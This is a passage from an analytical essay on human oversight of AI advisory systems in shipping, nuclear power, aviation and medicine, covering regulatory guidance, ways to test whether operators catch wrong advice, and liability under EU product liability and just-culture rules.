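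The IMO planned to begin with a voluntary code. Its timetable, revised in June 2025, scheduled adoption for May 2026 and then a period of gathering experience. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, owners must meet the code's expectations only if a national authority requires it. There is a similar gap in training, because the IMO's main convention on seafarers' qualifications covers people serving on board. A remote operator could therefore do a navigator's job without falling under the same international standard.

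In experiments published in 2024, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues had licensed navigators supervise a simulated collision-avoidance system in traffic of varying complexity. The displays showed different amounts of information about what the system had detected, how it had analysed the situation and what it planned to do. With more of this information, the navigators generally understood the situation better, and their workload did not clearly increase. Complex traffic made supervision harder.

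This result is more encouraging than those from MAHALO and ARTIMATION with air traffic controllers, perhaps because the navigators were supervising a system that acts and first needed to know what the ship was about to do. For the northbound ship, "giving way to vessel on starboard side, passing behind" is a reason any trained navigator can compare with the collision regulations.

But the experiments measured awareness, workload and task performance, so they are much weaker evidence that navigators would catch a wrong manoeuvre after hours of uneventful supervision. A display based on the ship's own sensors also could not show a fishing boat that those sensors had missed.

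### Nuclear control rooms

The nuclear industry learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania how badly a single indicator can mislead operators. A relief valve stuck open, and reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light in the control room had gone out. The light was working as its designers intended, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

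An AI system could mislead its operators in the same way. For example, software monitoring a cooling pump might display "bearing normal". This could mean that the vibration is within its usual range, that the software predicts no failure this week, or that it has received no data showing a fault. An operator who assumes the first when the message means only the third would repeat the mistake made with the valve light.

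In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to start from established nuclear safety engineering and to consider how much autonomy the AI has together with how serious its failure would be. They also discuss designing the surrounding plant to limit the consequences of an AI error, because nobody can yet estimate the probability of such errors as engineers do for conventional equipment.

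On human factors, the regulators want organisations to plan how people and AI will share the work. The people involved need to understand what the system can do, its limits and when to intervene, and need training to keep that understanding current. The principles are not binding and do not prescribe a type of explanation. An operator could meet these expectations without knowing why the software produced each output, as long as she knew what "bearing normal" meant and what to check when she doubted it.

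The stronger requirements come from older rules for control rooms. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required control room designs to reflect good human-factors practice. Its review guidance, NUREG-0711, now includes a test of the complete control room, in which trained crews work through normal operations, equipment failures and accidents in a realistic simulator. The applicant must show that the crews perform their tasks acceptably with the displays, procedures and staffing planned for the plant.

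A test like this could reveal problems that no manual would. If the pump software wrongly reported a healthy bearing during a simulated leak, evaluators could see whether the crew noticed the temperature rising on another instrument. But the test would have to include AI errors the crew did not expect. A small advisory program added to an existing plant may also count as too minor a change to require a full test, even if the staff come to depend on it.

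### Time, independent evidence and what the rules govern

The table compares the typical position in each field. Individual tasks within a field vary a great deal.

| Field | Time to check | Independent evidence | What the main rules govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Seconds for some alarms, days for some treatments | The patient, further tests, colleagues | Mostly documents and evidence about the product |
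| Shipping | Often several minutes | The view from the bridge, but only transmitted data ashore | Broad goals for displays and remote centres, voluntary at first |
| Nuclear power | Often longer, because automatic protection acts first | Many separate instruments and staff who can inspect equipment | Displays, training and demonstrated crew performance |
| Aviation | Seconds for a conflict, up to 20 minutes for a diversion | Instruments, radar and sometimes the view outside | Displays and pilot performance in the cockpit, with no general design rule for air traffic control |

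How much time operators have depends partly on how designers divide the work between people and machines. British nuclear regulators generally expect a plant's safety systems to protect it for the first 30 minutes of a fault without any human action, which gives operators time to compare instruments before they act. Hospitals and airlines can't always arrange this. For example, the first half-hour of stroke treatment can't be automated. Where designers can't create time, the FDA's approach is the most honest, because it doesn't count an explanation as a safeguard when no one would have time to read it.

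More time helps only if the operator has another source of information to check. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alarm can examine the patient without relying on the software. A remote navigator may have 12 minutes but only the sensors that gave the software bad data. A second type of sensor could help her more than a fuller explanation of how the software reached its output. A nuclear operator is usually better off than the navigator because she can compare instruments, as long as they don't all draw on the same faulty measurement.

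The form of the rule matters because each form can fail differently. People may never open a document, even a complete one, as happened with the source attributes. Professionals can see the right fact on a display and still misjudge its importance, as the pilots did when they saw a slightly wet runway marked in red. A test of crew performance directly measures whether people can use the output, so nuclear power has the most suitable model for the duty to make outputs usable. That model is also the most expensive, and it suits a plant with a full simulator and a stable crew much better than a hospital that runs dozens of predictive tools and changes them every few months.

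Hospitals could still use part of the method. A developer could give 20 nurses realistic sepsis cases, include some false alarms and missed infections, and count how often the nurses responded correctly with and without the software. That would cost far less than a reactor simulator, and a hospital would learn more from the result than from a heat map in a public summary.

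## How can a provider show that the duty has been met?

A developer that tested a sepsis alarm on 20 nurses would still have to decide which result counts as a pass. The AI Act requires that people be able to interpret an output and use it appropriately, but it sets no threshold for either, and the harmonised standards that might set one do not exist yet. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A provider could also defend whatever it had built as the best possible option. Outsiders can rule out this defence if the provider has to state, before any test, what operators must be able to do and how often they must succeed.

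For the software that advises a turn for one of two converging airliners, the provider could commit to two statements:

- Interpretation: at least 95% of licensed controllers can say whether "20 degrees right" counts from the present heading, and which other aircraft the software checked.
- Use: in a busy simulated sector, controllers refuse at least 80% of wrong turns and accept at least 90% of right ones, while there is still time to act.

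These percentages are invented, and choosing real ones means deciding how much risk is acceptable. The second statement needs both figures, because a controller who refused every turn would easily meet the first figure. It also needs the time limit, because a correct decision that takes 30 seconds may come too late to keep the aircraft apart.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
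|---|---|---|
| Inspection of documents | The provider supplied the information and controls | Whether anyone understands or uses them |
| Comprehension test | Operators know what an output means | Whether they apply that knowledge when busy |
| Ratings of trust or satisfaction | Operators like the display and expect to use it | Whether the system deserves their trust |
| Simulator trial with wrong advice | How often operators refuse wrong advice and follow right advice | Rare errors, and errors nobody thought to plant |

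Inspection takes the least effort. Langer and colleagues give sample checklist items, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes a check that users can switch AI functions on and off, which an inspector can do in a minute, and a check that operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which an inspector can't confirm from documents. Inspection is still worth doing. Checking whether the pilots' manual described every system able to move the stabiliser would have exposed the omission of MCAS.

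Comprehension tests and ratings can both make the wrong display look better. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI system's judgement of whether the fat content exceeded a certain level. The system was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the system had recognised.

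In the first experiment, 183 people had to predict the system's answer, a common way to test whether people understand a model. They got 64% right whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients. In the second, people judged the meals themselves with the system's advice. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredient list. But they trusted the system more when it listed ingredients, and 68% found that version more helpful. A provider using only the prediction test would have concluded that the displays were equally good, while one using people's ratings would have chosen the ingredient list, with which people caught fewer of the system's errors. A repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

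The participants were members of the public judging food, so the gap might be different for controllers. Asking people what a figure means also tests interpretation better than asking them to predict a model's answer. A controller who thinks the software checked all traffic when it checked only one aircraft has misinterpreted the output, whatever she does next. Passing such a test is necessary, but it doesn't show that a controller will remember the limitation with twelve aircraft on the screen.

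Ratings are the weakest of the four because a high score can reflect misplaced trust. Strong trust is appropriate if a system is almost always right, but dangerous if it fails in bad weather. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias. A provider that changes its display to raise ratings could therefore make it more persuasive but less safe.

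The best argument for ratings is that some are informative. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question trust scale whose scores changed when researchers changed how trustworthy a system was, and predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But the review also concludes that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asks participants to flag errors as well as rate their trust, because stated trust does not reliably predict behaviour. Ratings are useful for finding out why controllers dislike a display or have stopped using it.

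The remaining option is a trial, in which operators work with the system for a set time while researchers count how many planted errors they catch. Providers can't simply borrow results from published research, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people, and seven used a simulated AI system. A convincing trial would need ordinary controllers, a normal workload and mistakes the software has actually made, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. It would also include conflicts the software fails to report, where the controller has no output to reject.

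Such trials are expensive. According to Langer and colleagues, they need specialists in human behaviour, the results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear whether a trial must be repeated after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a trial when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. It seems better to base that decision on how much harm a missed error could do, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong.

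### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Many common measures of reliance don't show whether the reliance was appropriate. Raees and Papangelis list the share of advice that people agree with and the share of decisions they change after seeing it, neither of which depends on whether the advice was right. Two newer measures take that into account. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the AI system is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps that answer when the system is wrong.

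Both require the controller to decide before seeing the advice, which would change her normal task. Signal detection theory uses only her final decision.

The theory treats each piece of advice as arousing some degree of suspicion, with wrong advice arousing more on average. The controller refuses when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and right advice arouse, measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) notes that a d′ of zero means she cannot tell them apart at all. The formula, as given in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), is:

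d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit means rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice. Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose a provider tests two displays, each with 200 advisories, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advisories refused | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
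| Right advisories refused | 9 of 180 (5%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Calculation | −0.253 − (−1.645) | 0.524 − (−0.524) |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.05 |

Operators with display B catch six more errors, and a provider could truthfully advertise that, but they do so only because they refuse more advisories of both kinds, right and wrong. If operators with display A also refused 54 correct advisories, a d′ of 1.39 implies that they would catch about 16 of the 20 wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises the usual measures of accuracy and agreement because they don't reveal such shifts in the operators' threshold for refusing.

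Overall accuracy is especially misleading here because someone who accepted every advisory would make 180 correct decisions, more than operators make with display A (179) or display B (140).

The display with the higher d′ is still not always the better one to install. Compared with A, display B prevents six errors but adds 45 needless refusals, or 7.5 for each error prevented. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best threshold depends on how often errors occur and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If following a wrong turn is more than 7.5 times as harmful as refusing a right one, B gives the better result as operators now use the displays. That is plausible for aircraft on a collision course, although each needless refusal also uses up time. Training operators to be more suspicious with display A would be better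 still, if it worked.

### How many wrong advisories are enough?

Twenty wrong advisories are too few to choose between these displays. Even if every decision were independent, each d′ would have a margin of error of about 0.6, so the difference between 1.39 and 1.05 could easily be due to chance. The trial does clearly show that operators refuse more with display B.

If operators catch all 20 errors in a test, the hit rate is 100% and its Z value is infinite. The usual correction, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* applies, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of errors in the test. With this correction and a 5% false-alarm rate, catching 20 out of 20 gives a d′ of 3.60, and catching 200 out of 200 gives 4.45. Much of the result depends on the size of the test, so it is clearer to report how high the true failure rate could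 still be.

If operators follow wrong advice with probability p, the chance of no such failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on p. Thirty trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures, or about 470 with one.

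All 300 trials must involve wrong advice. If one advisory in ten is wrong, that requires 3,000 advisories, and at a more realistic rate of one in 200, it requires 60,000. Planting errors more often reduces the number of advisories needed but makes operators more watchful. Ten controllers who each receive 30 wrong advisories do not provide 300 independent trials, because a controller who has caught one error will look for the next, and one careless controller can account for many of the failures.

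An airline could collect 300 nearly independent trials during regular mandatory simulator training by giving each of 300 pilots one unannounced piece of wrong diversion advice. The errors would have to vary, or pilots would warn their colleagues.

A provider may not need to show that operators follow as few as 1% of wrong advisories. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 advisories and operators follow at most 10% of the wrong ones, no more than one advisory in 10,000 leads to a wrong action. Showing the 10% limit takes only 30 trials with planted errors, provided operators catch every one. But this calculation holds only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones and operators stay as alert when errors are rare. Operators may also struggle to catch all 30, since six of eight pilots in one group of the Hamburg experiment overlooked the extra traffic at Hanover.

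### Building a case from the evidence

An assurance case connects such results to the claim they are meant to support. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* builds one for Project Bluebird's digital twin, a simulation of UK en route airspace in which AI agents learn to control traffic. The case breaks a general goal into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The eleventh claim is that the agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity.

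The argument for that claim starts with a display that looks like the one controllers use. Like Falcon's, it draws planned paths and circles the relevant aircraft. Experts then judge whether they would have considered the same aircraft relevant, and developers must establish this separately for each type of agent. The framework links these features to EASA's objectives. The circles give the context of a decision, and the planning strips show the usual way of reasoning. The display leaves out most of the agent's internal decision tree because an assessor has no time to read it. The framework also suggests counterfactuals, such as that the agent would have given no instruction if the other aircraft had been 1,000 feet higher.

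By its own description, the framework maps evidence still to come, and it contains no claim that the digital twin has already been assured. It excludes parts of EASA's guidance on explainability. Agents are expected to keep aircraft separated at all times, but the framework's overview gives no pass mark for explanations. The assessors are also judging an agent's plan rather than acting on its advice, so their approval of the circles would not show that a busy controller would notice a missing one. A trial could test this by leaving out the circle around a third aircraft.

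Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a template for describing human oversight, which they tried on air traffic control, hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It asks an assessor to describe:

- the task, the AI system and its known failures, the people using it, and their organisation;
- the purpose of oversight, the tools that support it, and the overseers' skills, authority and working conditions;
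- how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

The assessor repeats the last two parts for real-time oversight, for longer-term oversight by engineers and supervisors, and for checks on legal compliance. In the hiring example, this exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. A completed template describes the oversight but does not test whether it works, and Gaube and colleagues accept that such testing remains difficult.

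Their account of what monitoring and intervention require could help a provider work out why a trial failed. If controllers accepted a turn towards a third aircraft, the display may not have shown that aircraft, or the controllers may have missed it or misread its path. They may also have recognised the danger but lacked the time or authority to refuse the turn. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a longer explanation would fix few of them.

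### Records after deployment

Records of real use can cover far more decisions than any trial. In Objective EXP-09 of its *Concept Paper*, EASA asks the applicant to provide a means of recording and retrieving the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the end user. According to EASA, the airline or other user organisation can use this data to monitor whether its operations are safe, the applicant to look for unexpected behaviour and changes in the input data, and investigators to reconstruct accidents.

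Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts. For safety monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and allow analysts to follow trends. For accident investigation, the data should also show when cooperation between the system and the end user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's actions at the workstation. To judge the operator's reliance on the system, analysts would need to know exactly what the display showed when the operator decided. They could not tell from a log containing only "advice issued" and "advice accepted" that a warning had been hidden behind another window.

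The simplest statistic from such records is the override rate, the share of advice that operators refuse. A low rate has several possible explanations:

- The advice is nearly always right.
- Operators accept it without checking.
- They had already chosen the same action. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance in such cases.
- Refusing takes too long, needs a supervisor's approval or counts against them. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance.
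- They accept the advice on the screen and then do something else.

If operators refuse 200 of 10,000 advisories and 200 of the 10,000 were wrong, the override rate is 2% whether they caught every error or none. To find out how many they caught, experts would have to review a sample of both accepted and refused advice without knowing what the operator did. In air traffic control, they could replay refused turns in a simulator to see whether the aircraft would have stayed apart. A random sample of accepted advice would contain few errors, so reviewers should add cases that were followed by a separate safety alert.

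The override rate is more informative when the provider knows the error rate, because the number of recommendations operators refuse limits how many errors they can catch. The electricity dispatcher's software was wrong in 20% of its recommendations during heatwaves. If dispatchers refused only 3% of the recommendations made in those periods, they caught at most 3 of every 20 errors. The network company could work this out from its logs and the provider's test results, which would give it good reason to doubt that its dispatchers were using the output appropriately.

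## Who is answerable when an operator misreads an output?

Transparency duties can move blame to the operator. Suppose a provider tells air traffic controllers that its software ignores aircraft in neighbouring sectors. Before the warning, a controller who followed its bad advice could say nobody had told her about this limit. Afterwards, her employer or a court can ask why she didn't allow for it, even though the provider could have fixed the software and she could not.

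This objection rests on four claims:

1. Once an operator knows about a limit, other people expect her to act on it.
2. She often can't, because she is busy or the limit is hard to spot in the case at hand.
3. The provider or her employer could have prevented the error more easily.
4. They escape responsibility because she had the information.

### How operators absorb the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person operating it. The article is about blame in the press and official reports rather than legal liability, but Elish thinks perceptions of blame can influence the law and stop people from using their legal rights.

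Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a newspaper blamed human error in a headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet the operators had to infer the cooling-water level from another tank, because the control room didn't display the reading that the automatic system received.

Certification can produce the same result. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it disconnects properly and the crew then lose control, as on Air France 447, the crew are the only part of the system that has failed by that standard.

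The case in the article most relevant to transparency is its one counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25. In the 1980s, the machine wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, whereas Elish believes the Air France pilots had enough information to react.

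That contrast supports the claim that operators are blamed more when they have been given more information, but timing could also explain it. The Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Three accidents are too few to separate the two explanations. The technicians' ignorance did not protect the patients, just as Boeing's silence about MCAS did not protect the Lion Air crew. Withholding a system's limits from operators may spare them some blame, but it makes an accident more likely.

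### Can operators do what the rules assume?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. Second, because the rules rely on people to do so, they create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the resulting harm.

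Experiments on reliance support much of the first point. In the Hamburg diversion test, six of the eight pilots who were given only recommendations overlooked the extra traffic, even though the researchers had told them about the assistant's limits. Had this been a real accident, an investigator could truthfully have written that those pilots knew about the limits.

But in the same test, seven of the eight pilots with the plain table did think about the traffic, so this inability isn't universal. It is fairer to expect operators to catch errors when they have their own evidence and enough time to use it.

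Green's second point is harder to test, since none of these experiments measured whether vendors became less accountable. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS illustrates the danger. But regulators examine aviation equipment before it is used, so they have a chance to reject such an assumption, which the buyers of many government algorithms may not have.

Unclear responsibility could also make decisions worse. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, warns that if pilots shared decisions with an AI system, they might try to shift liability away from themselves instead of seeking the best outcome. For example, a pilot might follow the system's advice to divert, despite her doubts, because she would find it harder to defend herself if she refused and the advice proved right.

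The objection has good replies. A controller who refuses a turn and delays a flight can cite the documented limit to her supervisor. Without it, she has only a hunch against software that is usually right. Pilots and controllers also want to keep the final decision, and they need the relevant facts to exercise professional judgement. A published limit proves that the provider knew about the problem, which can help an injured person's claim. Where Article 26 of the AI Act applies, the employer also has its own duties towards the operator.

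These replies all assume that the operator can use the information. If a controller has six seconds to act and the system's limit is stated in one line of a long manual, that line hardly helps her, but others can still quote it against her.

### What the new product liability law says about warnings

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An air navigation organisation that develops software for its own use can also count as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

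A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, but according to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, which includes reasonable kinds of misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. A provider therefore takes a legal risk if it relies on a tired controller to remember a detail deep in the instructions.

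The directive also helps injured people obtain evidence. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant material, and the defendant may have to compile it in an understandable form. For AI software, the material could include test results and logs, subject to protection for trade secrets.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect in several situations, including these:

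- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last presumption can also cover the causal link. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and says a claimant need not explain the system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. Manufacturers may rebut every presumption. A breach of Article 13 of the AI Act could help the claimant under the second presumption, if a court accepts that the article is the kind of safety requirement that presumption covers.

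If a defect and a third party's act, such as an operator's misreading, together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced. The manufacturer can still seek a contribution from others under national law, so the operator's employer may end up paying part of the compensation.

The directive covers death, injury, some property damage and lost data, but not near misses or damage to an airline's aircraft. It also excludes claims over nuclear accidents governed by international conventions. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Providers of hard-to-predict AI models will probably try this defence.

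### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany published its law on 27 October. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed France and Spain among the states without significant progress. A Swedish parliamentary committee has backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government says it will meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that no draft had been published by 4 December.

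Delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden propose to ease the claimant's burden by no longer requiring that difficulties of proof be "excessive". The German law lets courts order disclosure of evidence from third parties too, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026).

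In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI liability directive, to cover fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. National law therefore still governs claims against a hospital or an air navigation organisation for using AI carelessly.

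The loss is smaller than it seems for advisory systems, because the proposal's preamble excluded damage from a human decision in which AI had only provided advice. The ground for this exclusion was that such damage is no harder to trace to a person than before. That reasoning suits a claimant looking for someone to sue, but it is much less fair to the operator, who is usually the easiest person to trace the damage to.

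### Just culture

In aviation, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 protects staff who make honest mistakes. Under its "just culture", organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The purpose is to encourage reporting, because a controller who expects punishment may keep quiet about a near miss that others could have learned from.

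Transparency could narrow this protection, because if training has covered a limit of the software, ignoring that limit may no longer look commensurate with the training. But an employer may generally use a report against the person who made it only for wilful misconduct, or for a serious disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Forgetting one line of a briefing on a busy shift is very unlikely to meet that high threshold. However, the rule does not protect operators from national criminal law, so a prosecutor may take a harsher view than an employer.

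Aviation professionals seem reluctant to blame the operator. EASA asked 231 of them about a digital controller that resolves conflicts automatically while a human colleague plans the traffic. The digital controller fails and two aircraft come too close, without further consequences. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports whom the respondents would hold responsible and whom they would hold accountable:

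| | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| The air navigation organisation | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| The system's designer | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| The system's manufacturer | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| The approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| The human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |

EASA emphasises that respondents most often held the organisation using the system responsible. But if the same company designs and manufactures the system, its combined share of responsibility is 37.6%, slightly more than that of the organisation using it. Almost all respondents (98.3%) wanted rules on accountability. One feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

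The results may not carry over to a controller who accepts bad advice, because the human planner in this scenario had not approved anything. One respondent would have held the planner accountable if it were completely clear that the AI was only an aid, and providers describe most advisory software that way. EASA recruited partly through its AI community, and about three-quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI. Ordinary controllers might answer differently.

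### A wrong turn with a sound reason

Suppose the controller's software recommends that the eastbound airliner turn 20 degrees right, and displays "smallest deviation that clears northbound traffic". The explanation is true, but the software checks only aircraft in her sector, and the third aircraft is still in the next one. The manual mentions this limit once, and her employer covered it in a briefing eight months ago. She accepts the recommendation within six seconds. The turn takes the airliner towards the third aircraft, the pilots follow a collision alarm's instruction to descend sharply, and a passenger not wearing a seat belt breaks a hip.

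The passenger would probably claim from the airline first, because the Montreal Convention generally makes airlines liable for accidents on board without proof of fault, up to a limit. Under the new directive, the passenger could also sue the software company if it sold the software after 8 December 2026. The company might argue that it supplied only information, which the directive does not count as a product. This defence seems weak, since the directive expressly covers AI systems and the harm came from what the software calculated.

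The company's better argument is that the manual disclosed the limit. The passenger could reply that a tool for keeping aircraft apart should check all nearby aircraft, or at least show when it has not. Test results could reveal whether the company knew that controllers overlooked the limit. If the court found the software defective, the company could not reduce the passenger's compensation by blaming the controller.

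The controller should keep her just-culture protection. She made a quick decision for a plausible reason. Although the third aircraft was visible on her radar, nothing suggests that she noticed the danger and ignored it. Her employer is more answerable if it never trained controllers for such cases in the simulator. If the incident left her with a medically recognised psychological injury, she could claim against the software company, but a court could reduce her compensation for her own negligence.

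Small changes to the display could alter the outcome considerably:

| What the screen said | The company's likely position | The controller's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| "Clears northbound traffic" | Weak, because it could foresee that a busy controller would forget the manual | Good, because the stated reason was true but incomplete |
| "Clears all traffic" | Very weak, because the display was false | Very good |
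| "Clears northbound traffic; next sector not checked" | Much stronger | Weaker, because the warning was in front of her |

The last display is probably the safest of the three, but it moves the most blame to the controller. Whether that is fair depends on what ordinary controllers do when they see it. If most still accepted the turn in a realistic simulator trial, the warning did not make the software safe, and she did only what her colleagues would have done. If nearly all refused it, the company would have a good defence and her decision would be harder to explain.
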